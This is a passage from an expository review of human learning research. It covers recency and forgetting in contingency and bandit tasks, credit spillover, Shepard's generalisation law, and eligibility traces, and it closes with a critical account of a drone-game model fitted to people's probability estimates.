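Recency is easy to find in people's judgements of how strongly one thing predicts another. In *Effects of Trial Order on Contingency Judgments* (López, Shanks and colleagues, 1998), students diagnosed imaginary patients from their symptoms and were told the correct answer each time. In the first experiment, with 36 students and 160 patients, one symptom helped to predict a disease only in the first half of the series and another only in the second half. Over the whole series, the two symptoms predicted the disease equally well. On a scale from 0 to 100, the students rated the symptom that had helped early at 73.6 and the one that had helped late at 80.6.

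A second experiment used a sharper reversal, in which a symptom that had indicated a disease came to indicate its absence, or vice versa. On a scale now running from −100 to 100, participants rated the symptom that had indicated the disease in the early trials at 19.7 and the one that had indicated it in the late trials at 69.4. López and colleagues note that some earlier studies found no effect of order, but those used few trials.

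The delta rule predicts this recency. A third experiment, with 20 students, tested whether they had forgotten the early cases. After giving their ratings, which again showed recency, the students diagnosed all the types of patient again without feedback. They were right on 71.6% of the types from the first half and 70.3% of those from the second, against 20% for guessing. They could still retrieve much of what they had learned early, although it counted for less in their ratings. López and colleagues consider this a serious problem for the delta rule, in which new learning overwrites old. Still, accuracy on the early types had fallen by 21 points, from 92.5% at the end of the first half, compared with a fall of 11 points for the later types.

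*Recency, Records and Recaps* reports an experiment on repeated economic decisions in which giving people a record of past outcomes did little to improve their choices. This also suggests that people's reliance on recent outcomes isn't solely due to limited memory.

*In search of lost memories*, by Ten, Sakaki and colleagues, varied whether people needed to remember outcomes. Its 197 participants played a bandit task, in which people choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. Each of the 14 rounds had 25 choices on a grid of 121 tiles. In half of the rounds, payoffs stayed visible on their tiles, and in the other half they disappeared after 0.4 seconds.

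The researchers had predicted that people would earn less when the payoffs disappeared, but they found no reliable difference in earnings over whole rounds. An unplanned analysis showed a small disadvantage early in the round, which then shrank. People also chose tiles closer to their previous choice when the payoffs disappeared.

Ten and colleagues then fitted a model that stores every payoff as an episode, along with some noise. (It also lets a payoff inform guesses about nearby tiles.) The noisier an episode is, the less it moves the estimate away from its starting value. For a single payoff, and ignoring the effect of surprise, their formula implies that the share of its influence that survives is almost exactly

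e^(−w × age/25)

where age is the number of choices since the payoff and w is the person's recency weight. If w is 3, for example, 55% survives after five choices, 30% after ten and 9% after twenty. Surprising payoffs keep more of their influence.

The recency weights were higher when the payoffs disappeared, so memory seems to play a part. But the model with recency and surprise also predicted choices best when every payoff was still on the screen. Ten and colleagues suggest that people may not have attended to all the visible payoffs. People who did better on a separate test of working memory also did not have reliably lower recency weights. The parameter that a modeller labels "forgetting" may therefore partly measure attention.

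### Separating decay from displacement

Feher da Silva, Victorino and colleagues (2017), in *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching*, estimated the two separately. They had 84 people each guess 300 times whether a ball would appear on the left or the right. The ball appeared at random, but on one side 70% of the time. People who always chose that side would be right 70% of the time, while people who chose each side as often as the ball appeared there would be right 58% of the time. In the last hundred trials, participants chose the more frequent side 77% of the time.

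The model assumes that people look for patterns, such as what tends to follow two balls on the left. For each pattern they keep a value E for each side, and after every trial these values change as follows:

pattern that has just occurred: E ← AρE + u

all other patterns: E ← AE

The number u is 1 for the side where the ball appeared and 0 for the other. A represents decay, which affects every pattern, and ρ represents displacement, which affects only the pattern with new information. The typical estimates were 0.99 for A and 0.96 for ρ. Even with A at 0.99, decay shrinks a value by about 40% over 50 trials.

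Whether decay or displacement matters more depends on how often a pattern occurs. Two balls in a row on the rarer side come up about once in 11 trials. The values for that pattern lose about 10% to decay between occurrences and 4% to displacement at each occurrence. For two balls in a row on the more frequent side, which come up about every second trial, the values lose 2% to decay and 4% to displacement.

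In simulations with the fitted model, removing displacement raised choices of the more frequent side from 76% to 89%. Removing random exploration raised them to 94%. Feher da Silva and colleagues didn't simulate people without decay, because they assumed that decay doesn't depend on what people believe about the task.

These estimates describe the group. In tests on simulated players who chose about as randomly as the participants did, 300 choices by one player gave almost no information about her A or ρ. For someone who doesn't look for patterns, the two parameters can't be separated, because only their product affects her choices. A modeller who wants to measure decay in one person needs a task that leaves some options untouched for long periods.

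### Sudden revisions and delayed reactions

All the rules above change an estimate slightly after every outcome, but in Khaw and colleagues' ring-drawing task, people usually left the slider where it was. People may keep an estimate until the evidence against it is strong enough and then replace it, in which case old outcomes would lose their influence abruptly.

In experiments from 2024, described in the Psychonomic Society's *Probability estimation*, Mattias Forsgren, Peter Juslin and Ronald van den Berg tested how far these steps depend on the task. They varied whether people knew that the proportion of rings would change, and whether moving the slider took more effort than leaving it. They reproduced the accurate, step-like estimates of earlier studies only when both were true. Knowing about the changes shortened the steps, which suggests that people were following the proportion from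 draw to draw. A modeller who fits a delta rule to slider positions may therefore mistake a reluctance to move the slider for slow learning.

*Reliance on small samples, the wavy recency effect, and similarity-based learning* (Plonsky, Teodorescu and Erev, 2015) reports a pattern that is harder to reconcile with smooth fading. Feher da Silva and colleagues describe one of its tasks, in which a risky option brought a gain 90% of the time and a loss 10% of the time, while the alternative always paid nothing. Under the delta rule, the risky option is least attractive immediately after a loss and then recovers. But people chose it more often than usual for several trials after a loss, and only then less often. A later paper, *Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect*, reports waves after rare favourable outcomes as well.

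Plonsky and his co-authors explain the wave by assuming that people choose whatever paid best after similar sequences of outcomes in the past. Just after a loss, the current sequence differs from the one that preceded the loss, so the loss has little effect on the next choice. It starts to affect choices when the earlier sequence recurs, so in this account an old outcome can have more influence than a recent one.

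To reproduce the wave, their model had to match sequences of 14 outcomes. Feher da Silva and colleagues object that this is far more than people can hold in mind, and that there are 16,384 such sequences but participants had only a hundred trials. Shorter sequences may be enough for other findings. In *The partial-reinforcement extinction effect and the contingent-sampling hypothesis*, Hochman and Erev (2013) studied how long people stick with an option that has stopped paying, and got the best fit with sequences of four.

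The wave may also have a simpler cause. People often feel that a rare event won't happen again soon but becomes "due" after a while. Feher da Silva and colleagues found a wave in their data over the first hundred trials, with a dip on the fourth trial after a rare outcome, about when the next one would seem due. In the last hundred trials the wave was gone, and their model of gradual forgetting reproduced the pattern of choices. Gradual forgetting may therefore describe practised people better than beginners.

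Overall choice rates do little to distinguish these accounts. Someone who always picks the most frequent of the last three outcomes will choose a 70% option 78% of the time, and so will someone who picks the most frequent of three outcomes from anywhere in a long history. That rate is close to the 77% that Feher da Silva and colleagues observed.

### When forgetting is a mistake

If the chance of success never changes, old outcomes are as informative as new ones, and discounting them wastes evidence. In the long run, the variance of the delta rule's estimate is α/(2 − α) times the variance of a single outcome. With α = 0.2, the estimate is as reliable as the average of 9 outcomes, no matter how many the person has seen. With α = 0.579, it is only as reliable as the average of about 2.5.

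When the chance does change, a learner with a high learning rate adjusts faster. Suppose the chance falls from 80% to 20%, and three learners each estimate it at 80% beforehand. After three more attempts, the learner with α = 0.579 will estimate 24% on average, and the one with α = 0.2 will estimate 51%. A learner who takes the plain average, and had seen 50 outcomes before the change, will still estimate 77%.

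Decay can also be exactly right. Suppose the chance of success at some task is always either 80% or 20%, with a 5% probability of switching each day. Someone who knows it is 80% today should estimate 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2, or 77%, for tomorrow. Each further day without new evidence should move her estimate another tenth of the way to 50%. This is the decay rule with D = 0.5 and f = 0.1.

People do adjust how much they rely on recent outcomes, to some extent. In *Learning Myopia*, Jones and Sieck found that people learning to sort items into categories did this when successive outcomes were related. But *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* (2022) reviews research which found that people also have trouble detecting and adapting to change, and sometimes rely too much on their earliest experiences instead.

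Whether forgetting is an error also depends on what the person could have known. The participants who guessed where the ball would appear had no information about how the computer chose the side. Feher da Silva and colleagues suggest that repeated wrong guesses may have made them suspect that the odds were changing. If so, discounting old outcomes was reasonable, even though it lowered their scores.

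Ten and colleagues go further and describe forgetting as an adaptive use of limited memory. Their results only partly support this. As the theory predicts, people prioritised recent and surprising payoffs more when their memory was under greater strain. But those who discounted old and unsurprising payoffs most also performed worst. This doesn't refute the theory, since people with less memory to allocate might do badly however well they allocate it.

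## Spillover of outcomes onto neighbouring options, places and moments

Spillover lets an outcome influence judgements about something other than the option that produced it, whereas forgetting weakens its influence on judgements about that option. Credit can spread between similar options. For example, a climber who gets up one steep limestone route may feel surer about a steep limestone route in another valley. Credit can also spread through space, so that she feels surer about whatever route lies ten metres to the left, or through time, so that she concludes that stretching just before the climb helped. Real cases often mix these, because neighbouring routes tend to share the same rock and people tend to climb them on the same day.

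### Thorndike's spread of effect

The idea goes back to the American psychologist Edward Thorndike, whose law of effect holds that a satisfying result strengthens the link between a situation and the action taken in it. *After the Puzzle Boxes* (Hearst, 1999) describes the 1933 experiments in which Thorndike thought he saw this strengthening spread to neighbouring answers. People answered each word in a long list with a number from 1 to 10, and the experimenter arbitrarily called some answers right and the rest wrong. When the words came up again, people were more likely to repeat a wrong answer if it had been close to a right one in the list, and this tendency faded with distance in both directions. Thorndike considered this "spread of effect" the most significant finding of his career. He argued that it must be automatic, since nobody has a logical reason to repeat one wrong answer rather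 than another.

According to Hearst, later experiments support the spread to items just after the right answer, but not to those before it. An eligibility trace predicts the opposite, because it credits what a person did before the reward. Psychologists now usually explain the effect as generalisation between positions in the list. Someone may remember that an answer around fifth place was right, but be unsure exactly which one it was. Thorndike had considered this explanation but believed he could rule it out.

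### Sharing a payoff among neighbouring strategies

Roth and Erev put spillover into the same learning model as their forgetting parameter. When a strategy earns a payoff of x, a parameter ε diverts part of it to the strategies on either side:

chosen strategy: propensity + (1 − ε)x

each adjacent strategy: propensity + (ε/2)x

In one of their games, a simplified ultimatum game, one player demands between 1 and 9 units out of 10 and the other accepts or rejects. If the other player rejects, both get nothing. If ε is 0.05 and the other player accepts a demand for 7, the propensity to demand 7 rises by 6.65, and the propensities to demand 6 and 8 rise by 0.175 each. If the player's nine propensities started out equal and added up to 10, the chance of demanding 7 next time rises from 11% to 46%. The chances of demanding 6 and 8 are then 7.6% each, compared with 6.5% for each of the other demands.

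This small difference prevents the probabilities of strategies next to a favourite from falling to zero. If a player settles on one demand, the demands next to it each keep a probability of about ε/2.

Roth and Erev call ε a parameter for "experimentation", "error" or "generalization", but these are different reasons for a choice. A player may demand 8 out of curiosity, by mistake, or because the success of 7 makes 8 look promising. These choices may look the same, so when Erev and Roth later found that experimentation and forgetting improved their predictions, the result supported the formula but did not show that people generalise.

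The rule also does not account for what the outcome implies about neighbouring demands. When a player accepts a demand for 7, the rule gives 6 and 8 the same credit, even though the player would presumably have accepted 6 but might have refused 8.

### Generalising by similarity

Roth and Erev's rule stops at the nearest neighbours. In 1987 the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed a law for how generalisation fades over longer distances. If d is the distance between a familiar item and a new one, the tendency to treat the new one like the familiar one is

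g(d) = e^(−d/s)

where s sets how far the person generalises. The distance is psychological. Researchers infer it from how people respond to pairs of items, so two colours can be far apart for a painter and close together for someone else.

Shepard derived the curve from an inference problem. Suppose a bird finds that a berry of a certain size is good to eat and wants to know whether a berry larger by d is good too.

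1. Good berries cover some range of sizes. If the range has width L, and the first berry could lie anywhere in it, the larger one is also in the range with probability 1 − d/L, or zero if d exceeds L.
2. The bird doesn't know L, so it averages over all the widths it considers possible. If it gives each width a plausibility proportional to L·e^(−L/s), the average is exactly e^(−d/s).

Other assumptions about the widths give curves of nearly the same shape. The bird in this account can tell the two berries apart but still generalises, because it doesn't know where the range of good berries ends.

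Psychologists have studied this kind of inference with bandit tasks in which neighbouring options pay similar amounts. In the example grid from Ten and colleagues, the best of the 121 tiles is worth 75 points, and the four tiles that share a side with it are worth 63, 63, 67 and 74. A person gets only 25 choices, so she has to guess the value of most tiles from the few she has tried.

Their model makes these guesses with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates an untried option from its similarity to the options already tried. The similarity of two tiles at distance d is e^(−d²/(2s²)), a bell curve instead of Shepard's exponential. With s = 2, the similarity is 88% for the next tile, 61% at a distance of two and 14% at four. Shepard's curve with the same s gives 61%, 37% and 14%, so a model with the bell curve generalises much more to close neighbours.

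"Forgetful generalization", as the paper calls it, multiplies this similarity by the fading of memory. If we leave out the effect of surprise, and the payoffs seen since then came from far-off tiles, the share of a payoff's influence that reaches another tile is approximately

e^(−d²/(2s²)) × e^(−w × age/25)

where w is the recency weight. Suppose a tile pays 40 points more than the person expected, with s = 2 and w = 3. The model immediately raises its estimate for a tile two squares away by 24 points. Five choices later, only 13 of those points are left. The full formula also corrects for overlapping evidence. If two adjacent tiles each pay 40 points above expectation, each gets about half the weight it would have alone, because the second mostly confirms what the first already suggested.

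People behaved roughly as such a learner would, choosing closer to a tile the higher its payoff. But they would do the same if they simply stayed near high payoffs. The model comparison can't distinguish these explanations, because every model that Ten and colleagues compared includes generalisation. They tested which kind of forgetting to add, and relied on earlier experiments to justify including generalisation. Hiding the payoffs raised the recency weights but had no reliable effect on how far people generalised, which suggests that forgetting and generalisation are separate.

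### Eligibility traces on a path of four states

Spillover through time needs a record of what came before. Suppose a learner walks through four rooms, A, B, C and D, and then reaches a goal that pays 1. All her estimates start at zero. The eligibility trace of a room is set to 1 when she leaves it, and shrinks by a factor γλ at every later step. Here γ is the discount factor and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how long the trace lasts. After each step, every room's estimate changes by

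learning rate × prediction error × trace

The table follows her first walk with γ = 1, λ = 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.4.

| Step | Prediction error | Trace of A | Trace of B | Trace of C | Trace of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B to C | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C to D | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| D to goal | 1 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| **Estimate afterwards** | | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

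No room's value changes until the last step, which produces the walk's only prediction error. That error updates all four rooms at once. With λ = 0 there is no lasting trace, so credit moves back only one room per walk and reaches A on the fourth. With λ = 1 and no discounting, all four rooms get equal credit.

The parameter λ mainly affects how fast she learns. If she repeats the walk many times, her estimates approach the same values whatever λ is, so a modeller who wants to know whether people have such a trace has to look at their first few attempts.

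### Tests of the trace in people

Bogacz, McClure and colleagues (2007), in *Short-term memory traces for action bias in human reinforcement learning*, found indirect evidence of this spillover. Participants played an economic game in which the choice with the best immediate return was not the best in the long run. The time between choices had a seemingly counterintuitive effect on how well they did. Temporal-difference learning with traces that lasted over several actions accounted for this effect.

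*One-shot learning and behavioral eligibility traces in sequential decision making* (Lehmann, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports a more direct test. Participants saw one picture at a time and pressed one of two buttons to move to the next, until they found the goal. They were not told that the computer had fixed the route of the first run. Whatever they pressed, they passed through a picture two steps from the goal, then one a step away, and then reached the goal. The buttons they had pressed became the correct ones from then on.

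The second run started from a new picture and soon returned people to one of the two they had seen. A learner without a trace has learned nothing yet about the picture two steps from the goal, so it should press the correct button there half the time, but people pressed it 85% of the time. The result was similar when sounds or places on the screen replaced the pictures. The three versions had 12 to 22 participants each.

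A control experiment tested whether people repeat their choices even without a reward. Ten participants returned to a picture without having found any reward in between, and they repeated their earlier choice 56% of the time, which was not statistically distinguishable from chance. This suggests that the repetition depended on the reward.

Lehmann and colleagues estimated λ at between 0.69 and 0.96, depending on the version. The trace decayed with a time constant of about 10 seconds, so an action 10 seconds before the reward gets 37% of the full credit and one 20 seconds before gets 14%. But three other algorithms fitted about as well, including one that stores the whole run and updates everything at the end. The experiment therefore rules out learners that pass credit back one step per run, but it doesn't show that people keep a fading trace.

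### Rewards that arrive after other choices

In that experiment the earlier actions had led to the goal, so crediting them was correct. When unrelated choices come between an action and its reward, a trace wrongly credits those choices too.

In *Information uncertainty influences learning strategy from sequentially delayed rewards*, Maulhardt, Solway and Charpentier (2026) gave 142 people a task in which rewards from different choices could arrive together. Four of the eight objects gave points immediately and four gave them two trials later, and the amounts drifted over time. In one session, people saw only the total on each trial. A total of 5 points, for instance, might include 1 from the current choice and 4 from the choice two trials earlier, but none from the choice in between. In the other session, people saw the immediate and delayed amounts separately.

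The study compared an eligibility trace, which gives that middle choice part of the credit, with a selective rule that credits only the two choices that could have been responsible. When people saw only the sum, the trace described their behaviour clearly better. When they saw the amounts separately, the selective rule did slightly better for those who had started with separate amounts, but the trace still did better for those who had started with sums. A mixture of the two had the best score in all four cases, though its lead over the trace alone was statistically clear in only one.

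People who saw the amounts separately did track which reward belonged to which choice. After choosing an object whose reward came two trials later, they were 21 to 30 percentage points more likely to choose it again if that reward was positive rather than negative. The reward that appeared straight after the choice, which this choice hadn't earned, also made a difference of 4 to 13 points. This doesn't prove that credit spilled over to the wrong choice, because simulations of the selective rule, which never credits an unrelated choice, also produced a difference of 2 to 11 points.

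People can also spread credit too little. *Delayed reward information is underweighted in reinforcement learning with dispersed feedback*, by Cotet, Poensgen and Krajbich (2026), reports experiments where each choice earned two amounts, one shown immediately and the other after the next choice. The screen showed which choice each amount belonged to. Both amounts counted equally, and participants received all their money at the end, so even impatient participants had no reason to prefer the amount shown first.

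Participants in two studies gave immediate points more weight than later points, even though the option with the higher total was better. The extra weight was a factor of 2.4 in the first study (87 people analysed) and 1.4 in the second (90 people). Suppose one option gives 8 points now and 4 later, for a total of 12, and another gives 5 now and 9 later, for a total of 14. Someone who multiplies immediate points by 2.4 values the first option at 23.2 and the second at 21, and so picks the worse one. In the first study, people chose correctly 88% of the time when the better option also had the larger immediate amount, but 53% of the time when the worse option had it.

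The bias grew with practice. It also appeared in 57 people who watched someone else's choices before making their own, so it doesn't depend on a feeling of having caused the immediate result. In the first study, Cotet and colleagues estimated average learning rates of 0.27 for immediate amounts and 0.14 for delayed ones. But slower learning about delayed amounts doesn't easily explain a growing bias, because a delta rule with a low learning rate catches up after enough outcomes. Of 263 people in four studies, 31% were best described by a model with unequal weights and equal learning rates, and only 13% by one with unequal learning rates alone. Neither was needed to describe a third of the people.

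A single λ can't represent both of these 2026 results, because a long eligibility trace assigns credit to choices unrelated to the reward, while a short one leaves out the later half of the reward from a choice.

### When spillover is an error

Whether credit should spread from one option to its neighbour depends on how alike neighbours tend to be. Suppose each of two neighbouring climbing routes is equally likely to be easy, with an 80% chance of success, or hard, with a 20% chance. A climber who knows this starts with an estimate of 50% for each route. One success on the first route should raise her estimate for that route to 68%. How much her estimate for the second route should change depends on how often neighbouring routes are of the same kind.

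| Neighbours are of the same kind | Correct estimate for the second route | Share of the change that should spill over |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 64% | 80% |
| 50% of the time | 50% | none |
| 10% of the time | 36% | −80% |

The last row is plausible, since someone who finds her keys in one drawer should become less hopeful about the next. A climber who always lets 30% of the change spill over generalises too little in the first world and too much in the other two. Her fitted spillover parameter would be the same in all three, so we can't tell from the parameter alone whether she is biased.

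Generalising between neighbouring tiles was sound in the experiment by Ten and colleagues, because those tiles did give similar rewards. Generalising between neighbouring items was an error in Thorndike's lists, because the experimenter chose the right answers arbitrarily. For the people who saw only summed rewards, spreading credit over recent choices may have been reasonable, since they had to follow drifting rewards with no labels to separate the amounts. Underweighting the delayed amounts was plainly a mistake, since participants could have added two small numbers.

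An error about one thing can also be informative about another. In Lynn, Kahn and colleagues (2018), *Abstract representations of events arise from mental errors in learning and memory*, people pressed keys in response to sequences of 1,500 stimuli. The 15 different stimuli formed three clusters of five. Each stimulus had four equally likely successors, most of them in its own cluster. People reacted 35 milliseconds faster to a successor in the same cluster than to one in another, although they would have been equally prepared for all four if they had learned the probabilities exactly.

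Lynn and colleagues' explanation is that people sometimes misremember which stimulus came just before, and link the current one to an earlier one instead. The probability of a memory being off by Δt places is proportional to e^(−βΔt), where β is the precision of memory. Because a sequence tends to stay within a cluster for a while, most of these mistaken links join members of the same cluster. This makes the learner's estimates of single transitions worse but makes the clusters stand out more. Lynn and colleagues point out that forgetting at a fixed rate wouldn't do this, since it would only make the estimates noisier.

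To test whether a person's spillover is a bias, a researcher would have to give her a task in which neighbours are independent and enough feedback to notice this. Early spillover may just reflect her experience that neighbours are usually alike. If it persists despite the feedback, the case for calling it a bias is much stronger.

### Which places count as neighbours

The predictions of every spillover formula depend on what counts as a neighbour. Suppose a player moves east along a row of squares on a grid and then succeeds. The next table shows how much credit four other squares get under four rules, as a percentage of what the successful square gets. In the first two columns of figures, the neighbours share 20% of the reward, as in Roth and Erev's rule. The third column uses the bell curve with s = 2, and the last uses a trace with γ = 1 and λ = 0.5.

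| Square | Neighbours share a side | Neighbours share a side or corner | Similarity by distance | Eligibility trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step back on her path | 6% | 3% | 88% | 50% |
| Next square north, never visited | 6% | 3% | 88% | 0% |
| Diagonal square, never visited | 0% | 3% | 78% | 0% |
| Two steps back on her path | 0% | 0% | 61% | 25% |

Asking the player about the unvisited square to the north would distinguish the trace from the rest. Asking about the diagonal square would distinguish the first two columns, if her answers were precise enough. The first two rules also divide a fixed amount among a square's neighbours, so each receives less when there are more of them, whereas under similarity by distance the amount each receives doesn't depend on how many there are.

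Modellers must also choose how to measure distance. The model by Ten and colleagues uses straight lines, so a diagonally adjacent tile is closer than one two squares along a row. When they describe how far people moved between choices, they count steps along rows and columns, which makes the two tiles equally distant. Neither measure would suit a map with a river through it, where two places close together on opposite banks may be an hour's walk apart.

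Options at the edge of the range cause a further problem because they lack a neighbour on one side. In the simplified ultimatum game, 9 is the highest demand, so Roth and Erev let it keep the share that a higher neighbour would have received. They note that this biases the model slightly towards high demands, and that giving the share to 8 would have biased it towards lower ones. They chose the first option partly so that readers could not attribute their main result, that players' demands stay well below 9, to the rule.

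When strategies are plans, it isn't obvious which ones are "adjacent". In another of Roth and Erev's games, the second player's strategy specifies a response to each of the first player's three possible contributions (0, 2 or 4). Suppose her plan is to answer every contribution with 2, and the first player contributes 2. Roth and Erev's rule gives the spillover to the two plans that differ from hers only in the response to a contribution of 2. Those plans would have led to a different response in this round. A plan that differs only in the response to a contribution of 4 would have led to the same response and payoff as hers, but it receives no spillover.

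## A drone game used to fit all three biases at once

Computer scientists and psychologists at the University of Georgia fitted forgetting, spillover and probability weighting to a single set of judgements. Participants watched a drone cross a grid and estimated, at each move, how likely it was to arrive unseen. *On Modeling Human Learning in Sequential Games with Delayed Reinforcements* (Ceren, Doshi and colleagues, 2013) introduced the model, and Ceren's dissertation describes it at length. Earlier research on learning in games had mostly used short, repeated games in which people see what the other side did and get their reward immediately. In the drone game, the other side is hidden and the reward comes only at the end of a flight.

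### The game

The player's drone flies across a 4 × 4 grid of sectors, from a starting sector to a goal, along a path that the experimenters chose. The screen shows the whole path from the start. A hostile drone patrols the same grid on a fixed route. Players see where it starts and know that it flies in a loop, but it disappears after the first screen, and the experimenters don't tell them its route or speed. If both drones enter the same sector, the hostile drone "spots" the player's drone and the flight ends in a loss.

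At each point along the drone's path, players state the probability that it will reach the goal unseen, but they don't steer it. Each of the 43 participants watched 20 flights, ten for practice and ten for the test. The winning flights lasted 4, 6 or 8 moves, and Ceren analyses losing flights of 3 and 5 moves.

To check whether people were learning, Ceren fitted straight lines to their answers, separately for winning and losing flights.

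| | Winning flights | Losing flights |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 54% | 33% |
| Change per judgement within a flight | +5.4 points | +2.1 points |
| Change in that slope with each further flight | −0.13 points | −0.49 points |

Rising confidence within a flight is sensible, because less danger remains as the drone gets closer. If every move carried a 10% risk, the chance of success would be 66% with four moves to go and 90% with one.

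Ceren takes the shrinking slopes as the sign of learning. Someone who knew exactly how the hostile drone moved would know the outcome from the start, and her answer would stay the same throughout the flight. A bored player who stopped adjusting her answers would also produce a shrinking slope, though. The losing flights are better evidence, since their slope falls fast enough to turn negative before the twentieth flight, and boredom wouldn't make people lower their estimates as a collision approached. (A straight line can overshoot zero even if the real slope only levelled off, so this is suggestive at best.)

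The starting estimates are clearer evidence that people had some idea which flights would fail. Before anything had happened to the drone, they rated those flights 21 points lower than the others. They could see the path and the hostile drone's starting position, and on later flights they could also remember where it had caught them before.

### Paying people to be accurate

The Georgia team used the same kind of task in a companion experiment to test whether people's estimates could be improved. Some participants received payments based on their Brier scores and others did not. The team split each of these conditions in two, making four groups. In one half, participants stopped to discuss their estimates from seven earlier flights in detail with the experimenter, and in the other half they played without stopping.

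Paying players by Brier score rewards honesty as well as effort, because a player gets her best expected score by reporting the probability she believes, whatever it is. Suppose she believes the drone has a 70% chance. If she says 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates and says 90%, it is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse.

The payments made people's estimates more accurate. The discussions had no significant effect, with or without payment. All four groups did better than both random answers and an uninformed guesser, so people's estimates were informative even without payment.

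If payment alone makes estimates in this game more accurate, some of the error in unpaid estimates comes from a lack of care or effort. If the model used to fit the biases has only a learning rate, a spillover share and a weighting exponent as parameters, that error has to show up in the fitted value of one of those three.

### From a flight to a predicted answer

Ceren adapted four learners: SARSA, Q-learning and two versions of temporal-difference learning, TD(0) with no lasting eligibility trace and TD(1) with the longest possible one. Each state is a sector at a particular time step, so the learner keeps separate values for the same sector on the third and fifth moves. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for being spotted and 0 for every other move. Ceren fixed the discount factor at 0.9.

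For SARSA, the prediction of a player's answer takes three steps.

1. After each move, the learner updates the value of the sector the drone was in. A spillover share ε goes to the neighbours, so only 1 − ε of the reward counts here:

 Q ← Q + α[(1 − ε)r + γQ′ − Q]

 Q′ is the value of the next sector on the path. Each neighbour n gets a similar update, with the share ε:

 Qₙ ← Qₙ + α[εr + γQ′ − Qₙ]

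2. Values run from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win), so the model rescales them to run from 0 to 1. The simplest way is p = (Q + 1)/2.

3. Prelec's function, with exponent a, turns p into the predicted answer.

Forgetting has no parameter of its own. Ceren argues that the learning rate α already represents it.

With the SARSA parameters he eventually fitted (α = 0.579, a = 2.045 and almost no spillover), the learner starts with Q = 0 for a sector it has never visited. This rescales to 50%, which the weighting curve turns into a predicted answer of 62%. If the drone then reaches the goal from that sector, Q rises to 0.579 and the predicted answer rises to 95%. If the hostile drone spots it, Q falls to −0.579 and the predicted answer falls to 8%.

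### Five patterns of spillover

Because each state combines a place and a time, credit can spread across either or both. If the hostile drone spots the player's drone on the third move, the player might become wary of the adjacent sectors on that move, the same sector on the second and fourth moves, or both. Ceren tried five patterns of spread.

To test them, he divided the 43 participants at random into five groups of eight or nine. He fitted the parameters to four groups, predicted the fifth group's answers, and repeated this until each group had been the test group once. He fitted the parameters with the Nelder–Mead method, which keeps a small set of candidate parameter values and repeatedly replaces the worst of them. The error is the sum of the squared differences between predicted and stated probabilities over all the test groups.

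| Pattern | Who shares the credit | TD(0) | TD(1) | SARSA | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | 360.2 | 407.5 | 355.6 | 379.5 |
| Local | Adjacent sectors, same time step | 351.3 | 382.3 | 341.9 | 372.3 |
| Time step | Same sector, one step earlier and later | 361.1 | 400.2 | 346.4 | 371.8 |
| Local and time step | Both of these | 356.3 | 392.0 | 354.2 | 364.9 |
| All neighbours | Adjacent sectors at all three time steps | 348.2 | 383.4 | 343.5 | 358.1 |

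SARSA had the smallest error under every pattern, and its error was lowest under the local one. Ceren concludes that players became wary of the area around a sector but took into account how many moves had passed.

SARSA's advantage over Q-learning makes sense because players couldn't steer. They could see the whole path, so they had no reason to share Q-learning's assumption that the next move will be the best one available.

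The next table gives each learner's fitted parameters with its best pattern, and the error of the default version, which has no behavioural factors.

| Learner | Learning rate α | Spillover share ε | Exponent a | Error | Default error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARSA | 0.579 | 0.0004 | 2.045 | 341.9 | 355.6 |
| TD(0) | 0.570 | 0.215 | 1.905 | 348.2 | 360.2 |
| Q-learning | 0.491 | 0.809 | 1.420 | 358.1 | 379.5 |
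| TD(1) | 0.750 | 0.463 | 1.785 | 382.3 | 407.5 |

A model that guessed at random had an error of 891.2.

### The case for the model

The behavioural version beat the default version by 3% to 6% for all four learners. The test groups contained only people whose answers weren't used in the fitting, so the extra parameters can't have improved the results simply by overfitting to individual players. In a paired t-test, SARSA's improvement over the default was significant (p < 0.05), as was its lead over TD(0), the next-best learner.

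On winning flights, the behavioural SARSA model's predictions also tracked the rise and fall of people's average estimates from one flight to the next, through to the last. Within flights of all three lengths, the model reproduced the upward trend, but its predictions were too low on the longer ones. Ceren and colleagues think the model could be useful in networks where people and software make decisions together, because the software could anticipate an operator's confidence and take it into account.

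Ceren writes that the model gets close to human judgements but leaves room for improvement. The criticisms in the next five subsections come from reworking his equations and published figures, not from Ceren himself.

### The weighting curve bends the wrong way

Prelec's function is subproportional only when its exponent is below 1, and all four fitted exponents are above 1. With SARSA's exponent of 2.045, the weight of an 80% chance is 0.95 times the weight of a 100% chance. Dividing both chances by four, to 20% and 25%, lowers this ratio to 0.50, whereas subproportional weighting would bring it closer to 1.

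| Learner | Exponent | 10% becomes | 50% becomes | 90% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARSA | 2.045 | 0.4% | 62% | 99% |
| TD(0) | 1.905 | 0.7% | 61% | 99% |
| TD(1) | 1.785 | 1.2% | 59% | 98% |
| Q-learning | 1.420 | 3.8% | 55% | 96% |

Ceren notices that the exponents are above 1 and describes the curve as sigmoidal (S-shaped). He uses "subproportional weighting" loosely, for any tendency to give probabilities too much or too little weight at the extremes, which includes an S-shaped curve. But Kahneman and Tversky proposed the opposite curve. A gambler with SARSA's exponent would treat a 10% chance as almost no chance.

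The players may really have pushed their estimates towards 0 and 100%, as half of the people in Khaw and colleagues' ring-drawing task did. But the exponent may also be compensating for other parts of the model.

One possible explanation is the starting value. A sector that the learner has never visited has a rescaled value of 50%, and Prelec's curve can raise 50% only if its exponent is above 1. People's estimates on winning flights started at 54% and rose from there. If players were somewhat optimistic about unfamiliar flights, the model could represent this only by raising the exponent, which would also push low estimates towards zero.

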